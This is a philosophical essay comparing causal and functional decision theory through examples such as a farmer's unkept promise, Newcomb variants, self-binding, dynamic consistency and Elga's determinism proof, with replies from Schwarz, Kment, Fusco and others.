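Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count this advantage when the agent's own disposition brings it about. In that case, the question is which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it succeeds over its lifetime. But he thinks FDT goes further, and gives an example about having children. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist at all. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against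 having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have one. Followers of CDT in his position don't have a child and live happier lives.

Schwarz's engineer could also build a CDT agent with different desires instead of an FDT agent. Under CDT, a blackmail victim who is too proud to give in will refuse to pay. Similarly, a farmer who minds breaking her word enough will pay. Neighbours read her as they read any other payer, so she averages the same 63 as a farmer who follows FDT.

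This weakens the claim that followers of CDT do worse, because only those with certain desires do. The success of trustworthy people in ordinary life is also poor evidence for FDT, since they may just care about keeping their word. But this doesn't help a farmer who cares only about work and money and wants to know what to do. Supposing that she has a conscience would change the question, although she might well pay to acquire one.

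### Would a CDT agent simply pretend?

If promise-keepers do so well, a CDT agent could claim to be one whenever that was useful. It could also protect itself from others who did the same by recording how often self-described promise-keepers keep their word and trusting such claims accordingly.

Whether pretending works depends on what information the hearer has. If he learns about the farmer only from things that anyone can say or do, a pretender is as convincing as someone who will keep the promise, and she saves the wages. If he can detect what she will do in a way she can't influence, pretending is useless.

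Most real signs of honesty are somewhere in between, because people can fake them with effort and some success. Suppose that when a farmer is going to pay, her neighbour believes her 90 per cent of the time. Such farmers average 63, so a farmer who is going to refuse does better if he believes her more than 63 per cent of the time. Acting lessons might make her that convincing, in which case the claim that keepers do better is false for that neighbour.

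A defender of CDT may think it unfair that the critics add a channel that carries only the truth and then blame the CDT agent for failing to profit from it. If the neighbour can read the farmer's future conduct and she can do nothing to change what he reads, no act available to her would make use of the channel, so CDT can't be at fault for not recommending one. If she can change what he reads, CDT recommends doing so, and the obvious way is to bind herself.

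### Binding oneself in advance

If the farmer can bind herself to pay before her neighbour looks at her, and he will judge her as he judges any other payer, she can expect 63 instead of 10. CDT therefore recommends that she bind herself at any cost below 53. This is ordinary causal reasoning, because the binding causes her to pay and him to help.

A deposit, like the hitchhiker's watch, would still leave the farmer with a choice on payday. She could instead bind herself in advance to pay, so that she no longer has a choice. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes an agent that has bound itself as an automaton that carries out its plan without weighing its options. So he thinks a rational agent can end up taking one box, but can't rationally decide to. Similarly, a farmer who had bound herself would hand over the wages without deciding to, and CDT would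 not have to count the payment as a rational choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this concedes too much. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they argue, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one were bound. Binding takes foresight and often money, while an FDT agent gets the same benefit without either. They also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, but a CDT agent that could rewrite its decision rule would stop using CDT in cases where its behavior has yet to be predicted.

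However, it would keep using CDT where the prediction had already been made. Suppose the farmer can rewrite her rule on Monday. Tom sized her up on Sunday, and will decide on that basis whether to work for her on Friday. Ruth will size her up on Tuesday. CDT recommends a rule of paying Ruth, because that rule will cause her to help. It doesn't recommend a rule of paying Tom, because that rule can't change what he concluded on Sunday and would cost the farmer 30 if he came. If Tom foresaw this on Sunday, he won't come, and the farmer still loses his help.

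FDT recommends paying both of them. Some critics of CDT are less ambitious. Greene says that if a prediction was made before an agent was born, the agent's decision theory can't have influenced it, so comparing how such agents fare would test whatever produced them rather than their rationality. On this view, the argument from success applies only to predictions made after the agent could have adopted a theory.

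Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to call a theory rational if it advises its followers to abandon it as soon as possible. But the farmer doesn't quite abandon the theory when she changes her rule, because she chooses the change for its effects, and she leaves Tom out for the same reason.

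### Plans that the agent can't settle now

The farmer can predict today that she will refuse to pay tomorrow, and she may wish she weren't going to. But unless she can bind herself, she can't make tomorrow's choice today. Critics see this as a separate fault in CDT. It seems that a rational agent's choices should form a sensible plan, especially if its desires stay the same and it learns nothing surprising.

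In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz examines a puzzle from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An agent faces a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box. Before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. These are the total winnings:

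| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that forecast was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that forecast was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that forecast was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Once an agent has chosen its boxes, it should bet that the forecast was right, because it trusts the predictor. But whatever it chose and whatever the forecast was, it would have been $50 better off taking the other number of boxes and making the opposite bet. The standard argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that one shouldn't choose an act if one knows some alternative would have turned out better. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and here CDT violates it.

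Schwarz replies that an agent should do as well as it can with what it controls. When it chooses its boxes, it doesn't control the later bet, and when it bets, it can't change the boxes. He thinks an agent should treat its future acts like another person's. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. On this view, the farmer today is like someone whose business partner will refuse to pay tomorrow. She can take precautions against the refusal, but she can't make tomorrow's decision now.

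An agent that can settle its later choices in advance sometimes does worse than one that can't. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz lets the agent toss a coin to choose its boxes and assumes that the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. On the version of CDT he prefers, an agent choosing one step at a time takes one box, bets that the forecast was right, and gets $125. An agent choosing both steps at once can't settle on that plan, because as soon as it expects to take one box, taking two and betting that the forecast was wrong looks better. Its only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the forecast was wrong. This plan is worth $75 on average, because the predictor foresees that the agent will toss the coin and fills the box only half the time.

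A commenter on Schwarz's post offered a more damaging example. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the circle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor who is always right has forecast which box the agent will end up with. The predicted box is empty, the next one in the circle contains $100, and the remaining one contains a bill for $100 that the agent must pay.

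Suppose the agent picked A, and let x be the agent's probability that it will keep A. According to CDT, keeping A is worth 100x − 100, and swapping it for B is worth 100x − 60. Swapping is therefore $40 better whatever x is, so the agent pays $60 and gets an empty box. An agent who was going to keep A would also have got an empty box, but without paying. At the start, CDT ranks picking B and keeping it $60 above picking A and swapping it for B, since the agent ends up with the same box. So CDT initially recommends against a swap that it later recommends.

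Schwarz questioned whether this example met the conditions of the principles he had defended, but he still found it worrying. His point about control applies here too, since the first choice doesn't prevent the later swap. But the result is harder to accept than in Ahmed's puzzle, because here an agent who does the best it can at each step predictably pays $60 for nothing. In Ahmed's puzzle, an agent who takes one box and then bets on the predictor ends up with $125.

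### Reading the rivals as advice about commitments

One way to reduce the conflict is to treat FDT as a theory of which commitments to make and CDT as the theory of which acts are rational. An agent would commit, as early as possible, to doing whatever it would have been best to commit to. This can be rational under CDT because the commitment will influence all later predictions of the agent's behaviour. The farmer would pay because she had made such a commitment, and nobody would have to claim that her payment affects her neighbour's past forecast.

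This assumes that people can bind themselves just by resolving to do something, without a contract or a deposit. They can to some extent, as when someone gets up early because they decided to the night before, but the man who failed to form an intention to drink the toxin shows that resolve has limits. A general commitment also can't influence forecasts that other people made before the agent adopted it, so it doesn't give CDT agents all the benefits claimed for FDT.

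Such a commitment might not benefit the agent, either. Schwarz describes a case, Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts $1,000,000 in a box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but people committed to one-boxing in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Similarly, a gang of swindlers might recruit only people who would cheat a trusting neighbour, and a farmer who had committed herself to honesty would miss the opportunity.

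Yudkowsky and Soares would call such cases unfair, because the reward depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the demon in his case and the predictor in Newcomb's problem. A reader replied that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, whereas demons who reward untrustworthiness are rare. That seems right about most people we deal with, and it is a good reason to commit to honesty. But it is an empirical claim, and a CDT agent who believed it would make the same commitment.

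DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that FDT and similar theories have much of an advantage. He says he accepted this conclusion reluctantly, and he is sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If an agreement is worth committing to beforehand, a CDT agent can commit to it. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other, a CDT agent could submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. The program works like a promise the other side can check, and its influence is entirely causal.

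A commenter objected that if CDT agents keep committing themselves to act like followers of a rival theory, the rival theory has won. DiGiovanni answered that they make these commitments only when doing so influences what others expect. The two then discussed a case where an agent is asked for $100 if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, it gets $10,000, but only if a predictor expects that it would have paid had it lost. An agent that hears of this before the toss, in time to influence the predictor, should commit to paying, since this gains it $4,950 on average. If the agent first hears of it after losing the toss, and never had a chance to commit, FDT's supporters would generally still want it to pay. DiGiovanni thinks that agents who paid in such cases would just be $100 poorer.

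He also compares CDT with consequentialism in ethics. A consequentialist may follow firm rules because doing so has the best results overall, even if it sometimes leads to a worse result. It would be misleading to say that she has given up consequentialism. In the same way, a farmer who binds herself to keep her promises because of what that will cause is still following CDT.

### The premise in dispute

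Both sides can accept that it is profitable to be someone who pays if the predictor is good enough, and that a CDT agent who cares only about work and money won't pay. Schwarz and DiGiovanni both question how often this leaves followers of CDT worse off, since they can have other desires or bind themselves. But in some cases the agent wants only the money and had no chance to commit. The dispute in those cases is about the fourth premise, that a correct theory would not leave its followers foreseeably worse off than a rival's followers.

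This premise needs a restriction, because a demon could punish the followers of any theory. Critics therefore limit it to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does. A defender of CDT will ask what "depends" means. The neighbour decides whether to help by forecasting what the farmer will do, and by the time the farmer acts, she can't change that forecast. If only causal dependence counts, her problem isn't fair and the restricted premise doesn't cover it. If dependence through an accurate forecast also counts, the premise does cover it, but critics are then assuming that such dependence matters to rational choice, which CDT denies.

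Greene, like Yudkowsky and Soares, judges a theory by how its followers fare, including how other people treat them because of what they are going to do. Defenders of CDT judge it by whether it picks the best act available at the time. By their standard, the farmer makes no mistake on payday, and if she should regret anything, it is her failure to bind herself before her neighbour looked at her.

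## Can causal decision theory tell a speaker who cares only about truth to say what it believes?

The farmer makes false promises because she wants a day's work more than she wants to tell the truth. CDT should have no trouble with a speaker who wants only to say what is true. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe such a speaker, a scientist who is finishing a paper on whether the universe obeys a certain set of deterministic laws. In the paper's conclusion she must either endorse the laws or deny them, and her evidence strongly supports them.

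Let D be the claim that these laws hold without exception, and suppose she is 90 per cent confident of it. Writing something true is worth 1 to her and writing something false is worth 0. The standard version of CDT recommends denying D, however strong her evidence for it is. This conflicts with the seemingly obvious valuation, on which endorsing D is worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1, because nothing she writes can change the laws of nature.

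### If she had answered differently

Deterministic laws and the complete state of the world at any one time together settle everything that happens at every other time. So if D is true and the scientist endorses it, D and the state of the world in 1900 settled that she would. In any possible world where she denies D, either D is false or the state of the world in 1900 was different.

This matters because CDT's dependency hypotheses describe what would happen if the agent did one thing or another. On David Lewis's account of such claims, we imagine that history went exactly as it did until shortly before the act, when a tiny violation of the laws, a "miracle", led the agent to act differently. This usually gives sensible answers, but if the act needs a miracle, then D has an exception and so is false.

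In *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, McNamara (2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr that shows how odd this is. Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, he would have spent his whole career defending a false one.

The scientist faces three possibilities. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to endorse D or deny it, and that her choice is no evidence about whether D is true. Suppose also that if D is false, it would be false whatever she wrote.

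| Possibility | Her probability | Endorsing D would be | Denying D would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she will endorse it | 0.45 | True | True |
| D is true and she will deny it | 0.45 | False | False |
| D is false | 0.10 | False | True |

Endorsing D is worth 0.45 and denying it is worth 0.55, so CDT recommends denying it. Yet once she had denied it, she would still be 90 per cent confident that she had written something false. Making up her mind to endorse D doesn't help, because even if she were certain she would endorse it, endorsing would be worth 0.9 and denying would be worth 1.

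Dorr and others instead hold the laws fixed and suppose that the past would have been different in microscopic ways. Endorsing D is then worth 0.9, as it should be. But Williamson and Sandgren point out that the same problem arises for claims about history. Suppose the scientist is certain of determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in some exact state. If she had denied this, the past would have been different, so her denial might have been true.

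Schwarz described the underlying conflict in a 2014 post, *Decision-making under determinism*. An agent can't influence the past or the laws of nature, so it should apparently hold both fixed when comparing its options. But under determinism, only one act is compatible with both.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

Ahmed devised both the bet on the laws and a bet on the past. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, an agent who believes in determinism must choose between two bets on P, the claim that the state of the world yesterday was one that would cause her to take Bet 2.

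| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

CDT recommends Bet 1 because it leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, and she can't change what happened yesterday. But if she takes Bet 1, yesterday's events can't have caused her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that one is not taking that very bet.

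Someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem may be less impressed, because taking both is also evidence of a poor outcome. But two-boxers can at least say that the predictor might have made a mistake. If the agent is certain of determinism, she has no chance of winning Bet 1.

### Elga's two cases

Ahmed's arguments ruled out particular versions of CDT, but a better version might escape them. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, tries to rule this out with a proof about two cases. In both, an agent either raises its hand or doesn't, and is more than 50 per cent confident that D is true.

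In the first case, the agent cares only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods. Raising its hand counts as endorsing D, and not raising it counts as denying D.

| Betting on the laws | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises its hand | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't raise its hand | 0 | 1 |

The second case involves a claim H about the first moment of 1900. H is true if the state of the world at that moment, combined with D, entails that the agent raises its hand now. H doesn't imply that D is true. The agent strongly wants H to be true, which is worth M to it, and slightly prefers not to raise its hand, which is worth T.

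| Newcomb on the past | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises its hand | M | 0 |
| Doesn't raise its hand | M + T | T |

If M is $1,000,000 and T is $1,000, these are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the laws and the distant past in place of the predictor. The usual argument for taking both boxes therefore also supports the agent's keeping its hand down, because it then gets T more whether or not H is true.

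A causal decision theorist would therefore like to say that the agent should raise its hand in the first case but not in the second. Elga proves that no *suppositional* theory can recommend both. Such a theory values an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Supposing an act is like learning that one will do it under EDT, and like bringing it about under CDT. The proof assumes only that, on the supposition of either act, the agent's probabilities add up to 1 and assign that act probability 1. It therefore covers EDT, CDT and any other suppositional theory.

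### The proof

D and H can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. The letters a to f stand for the agent's probabilities for these combinations, supposing that it raises its hand or supposing that it doesn't.

| | H and D both true | H true, D false | H false, D true | H and D both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing it raises its hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing it doesn't | 0 | d | e | f |

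The two zeros follow from the definition of H. If H and D are both true, the agent raises its hand, so we rule out this combination when we suppose that it doesn't. If D is true and H is false, the laws and the past determine that the agent doesn't raise its hand, so we rule out that combination when we suppose that it does.

In the first case, raising its hand pays 1 if D is true, so it is worth a. Not raising it pays 1 if D is false, so that is worth d + f. Since raising must be the better option,

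d + f < a

In the second case, raising its hand pays M if H is true, so it is worth M(a + b). Not raising it is worth Md, plus the T that the agent gets for certain. Since not raising must be the better option,

M(a + b) < Md + T

which means that a + b − d is less than T/M. Keeping its hand down is supposed to be right however small T is compared with M, so a + b − d can't be any positive number, because a small enough T would then make the inequality false. Therefore

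a ≤ d − b

Combining the two results gives d + f < d − b, so f + b < 0. But f and b are probabilities, so their sum can't be negative.

An example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident of D and 50 per cent confident of H. If it keeps its confidence in D at 0.9 whichever act it supposes, a and e must both be 0.9. H is then at least 90 per cent likely if it raises its hand and at most 10 per cent likely if it doesn't. With the dollar payoffs, raising its hand in the second case is worth at least $900,000 and not raising it at most $101,000, so the theory gives the one-boxer's answer.

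If the agent keeps its confidence in H at 0.5 instead, then a is at most 0.5 and d is exactly 0.5. In the first case, endorsing D is worth at most 0.5 and denying it is worth at least 0.5, so the theory can't require the agent to endorse what it believes. Elga also proves that an agent who is more than 50 per cent confident of D can't keep its confidence in both D and H unchanged on either supposition.

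EDT avoids the problem by accepting the one-boxer's answer in the second case. Elga thinks causal decision theorists have several reasonable ways out, but wishes they didn't have to choose.

### Are these real decisions?

Joyce responded to Ahmed's bet on the past by denying that the agent faces a genuine decision. If deterministic laws and the past rule out one of its options, the agent couldn't have done otherwise and so couldn't have done better. The worry is that nobody would then make any decisions in a deterministic universe.

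Sandgren and Williamson explain how Joyce tries to avoid this in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020). Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to consider only whether it will rain, and neither rain nor dry weather settles whether they will take it. In Ahmed's case, the payoffs depend on what the laws and the past have settled, so the agent has to consider possibilities that each allow only one act. Joyce calls this "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one".

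Sandgren and Williamson object that people in such cases still need advice. In one of their examples, which of three claims is true determines what a person will do.

| | P is true | Q is true | R is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Second option | 100 | 0 | 0 |

P settles that the person takes the second option, and Q and R each settle that the person takes the first. Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. It seems clear that Barbara should take the second option and Ian the first, but if neither faces a decision, there is no advice to give them.

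Kment and Fusco read Joyce as saying that an agent who isn't certain of D should evaluate its options on the assumption that D is false. This would be very bad advice for the scientist. If D is false, denying it is correct, so on this reading she should deny D even if she is 99 per cent confident that it is true.

### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson propose that agents should give no weight to outcomes that could come about only if a law of nature were broken. In Ahmed's bet, winning $10 on Bet 1 is such an outcome, and so is losing $10 on Bet 2. Without those outcomes, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so the agent should take Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor could make a mistake without breaking any law, so an agent who follows their theory should still take both boxes.

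They give up the principle that an agent should always choose an option that causes a better outcome whatever the facts outside its control. They also leave open how sure an agent must be that an outcome would break the laws. If the agent must be certain, a very slight doubt could reverse the theory's advice, and if high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold.

This proposal doesn't help the scientist, so the pair's later paper offers two others. One is to allow *impossible* worlds, where the laws and the past match ours but the scientist does something they rule out. If D is true, it is still true in the nearest such world where she denies it, so her denial would be false. Endorsing D is then worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1. The obvious drawback is that CDT now relies on contradictory situations. Williamson and Sandgren think we can reason about them sensibly if the contradiction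 is confined to one place, but Elga notes that this gives up fairly basic assumptions about how suppositions work.

The other proposal is to read D as a claim about the actual world. If the actual world obeys the laws, that remains true of it even when we imagine another world where the scientist denies it. This makes sense for a bet with a bookmaker, who pays according to how things really are. It is less convincing for speech. Williamson and Sandgren acknowledge that in a world where the laws failed and the scientist denied them, she would mean *that* world by "the actual world", so she would be speaking the truth. A speaker who cares about uttering truths presumably cares whether her words would be true in the world where she says them.

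### Holding unaffected facts fixed

Kment keeps possible worlds but says an agent should evaluate each option assuming that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. So when the scientist considers endorsing D, she sets aside every hypothesis on which the past and the laws rule out her endorsing it. She does the same for denying D, then compares the results.

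The resulting theory matches EDT if an agent is certain that unaffected facts settle its choice, and CDT if the agent is certain that they don't. If the agent is uncertain, the theory takes a weighted average of the two. It therefore implies that an agent should take only one box in Newcomb's problem if it is certain that the past and the laws of nature settle its choice.

This makes the values of the options jump suddenly. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent reliable and the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the million is in the box. If the agent believes that past events make one option 99.99 per cent likely but do not determine its choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking two is worth $501,000. If it becomes certain that past events do determine its choice, the theory switches to EDT's values, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Kment replies that the jump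 is less surprising once we accept that each option should be evaluated on the assumption that it is possible, because the relevant probabilities jump too.

Kment's theory usually recommends endorsing D, but not always. In one of his examples, a speaker who cares only about truth considers three hypotheses:

- There is a 60 per cent chance that the laws hold and settle that the speaker will deny them.
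- There is a 10 per cent chance that the laws hold and settle that the speaker will endorse them.
- There is a 30 per cent chance that the laws don't hold and nothing settles what the speaker will say.

The speaker is 70 per cent confident that the laws hold. To evaluate endorsing them, it sets aside the 60 per cent hypothesis, which leaves a 10 in 40 chance (25 per cent) that the endorsement would be true. To evaluate denying them, it sets aside the 10 per cent hypothesis, which leaves a 30 in 90 chance (about 33 per cent) that the denial would be true. It should therefore deny the laws.

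Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But in his example the speaker's choice is no evidence about whether the laws hold, so after denying them the speaker would still be 70 per cent confident that it had said something false. The theory was supposed to let truthful speakers say what they believe, and it has not fully succeeded if it implies that the speaker should deny the laws.

### Beliefs that shift during the decision

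Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but denies that it shows a fault in CDT. The proof uses the same six probabilities in both cases. Fusco treats the laws of nature as an extremely accurate predictor, and points out that an agent's beliefs about a predictor's forecast can change while the agent is deciding.

Suppose a man lives in Hoboken. A predictor has left $10 there if she forecast that he would stay tonight, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that he would go there. If he is 75 per cent confident that she forecast he would stay, staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has an expected value of $3.75. He therefore leans towards staying, which makes him more confident that she forecast it and raises the expected value of staying further.

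Now suppose he faces a different offer. A predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she forecast that he would stay, and $5 is waiting for him in Secaucus in any case. Going leaves him $5 better off whatever she forecast. As he sets off, he becomes more confident that she forecast Secaucus. He began with the same beliefs in both situations but ended up with different ones because the prizes were different.

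Fusco thinks the same happens in Elga's cases. The agent becomes confident that it will raise its hand in the first case and that it won't in the second. By the time it acts, it is using different probabilities in the two cases, so the two inequalities no longer contradict each other. If it faced both cases at once, the payoffs would be added together, which would make a new problem. Keeping its hand down would be better in every circumstance of that problem only if T were larger than the prize for a true answer.

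This blocks the proof, but it doesn't explain why CDT would recommend endorsing D in the first case. On Lewis's account, denying D is better even for a scientist who is certain that she will endorse it. Elga's other result, that an agent can't hold its confidence in both D and H fixed, also applies to any beliefs that make D more likely than not, including beliefs that have shifted. Fusco seems to need the agent to hold D fixed in one case and H in the other, but tries to stay neutral about whether the laws or the past would have been different.

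McNamara's reason for treating cases differently is that what we should hold fixed depends on the question at issue. In a debate about whether Frank's law is true, we hold the answer fixed, so it is false that a glass of water would have ruined his career. When the scientist asks herself whether D is true, she should hold that answer fixed too, and she will find that endorsing D is better. Elga had mentioned a similar approach and warned that it would need a rule for choosing what to hold fixed, especially in cases that combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

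It would be simpler if one could hold both the past and the laws of nature fixed. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) develops a theory meant to allow this, but Schwarz explains in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* why he isn't convinced.

### Barns, laws and promises

CDT should still tell most speakers who care only about truth to say what they believe. Suppose a neighbour asks the farmer whether her barn roof leaks. She is 90 per cent confident that it does, and this time she cares only about giving a true answer. If determinism is true, a different answer would have required a tiny miracle or a microscopically different past, but neither would have changed whether the roof leaks. So "yes" is worth 0.9 and "no" is worth 0.1, and CDT recommends "yes". Williamson and Sandgren make the same point about bets on the weather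 or on who will be the next prime minister.

Most claims about physics don't raise the problem either. Lewis's miracle is small and happens just before the speaker acts, so it wouldn't falsify a claim that certain laws have held in every experiment so far. The problem arises for a claim that a law has no exceptions anywhere, even in the speaker's own brain. If we hold the laws fixed instead, it arises for claims about the exact state of the universe at some past time. Causal decision theorists can't dismiss these cases just because they are far-fetched, since Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too. But the fault seems to be in the account of what would have happened if the speaker had acted differently, and philosophers can revise that account without changing what CDT recommends about barns.

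Elga's result doesn't affect the farmer's false promise, which CDT recommends whether or not determinism is true. If she cared only about speaking truly, she could say "I will pay" and then pay, or say "I won't pay" and then refuse, because either act would make her words true. CDT would recommend that she do what she said, but caring about truth alone would give her no reason to prefer the option in which she pays.
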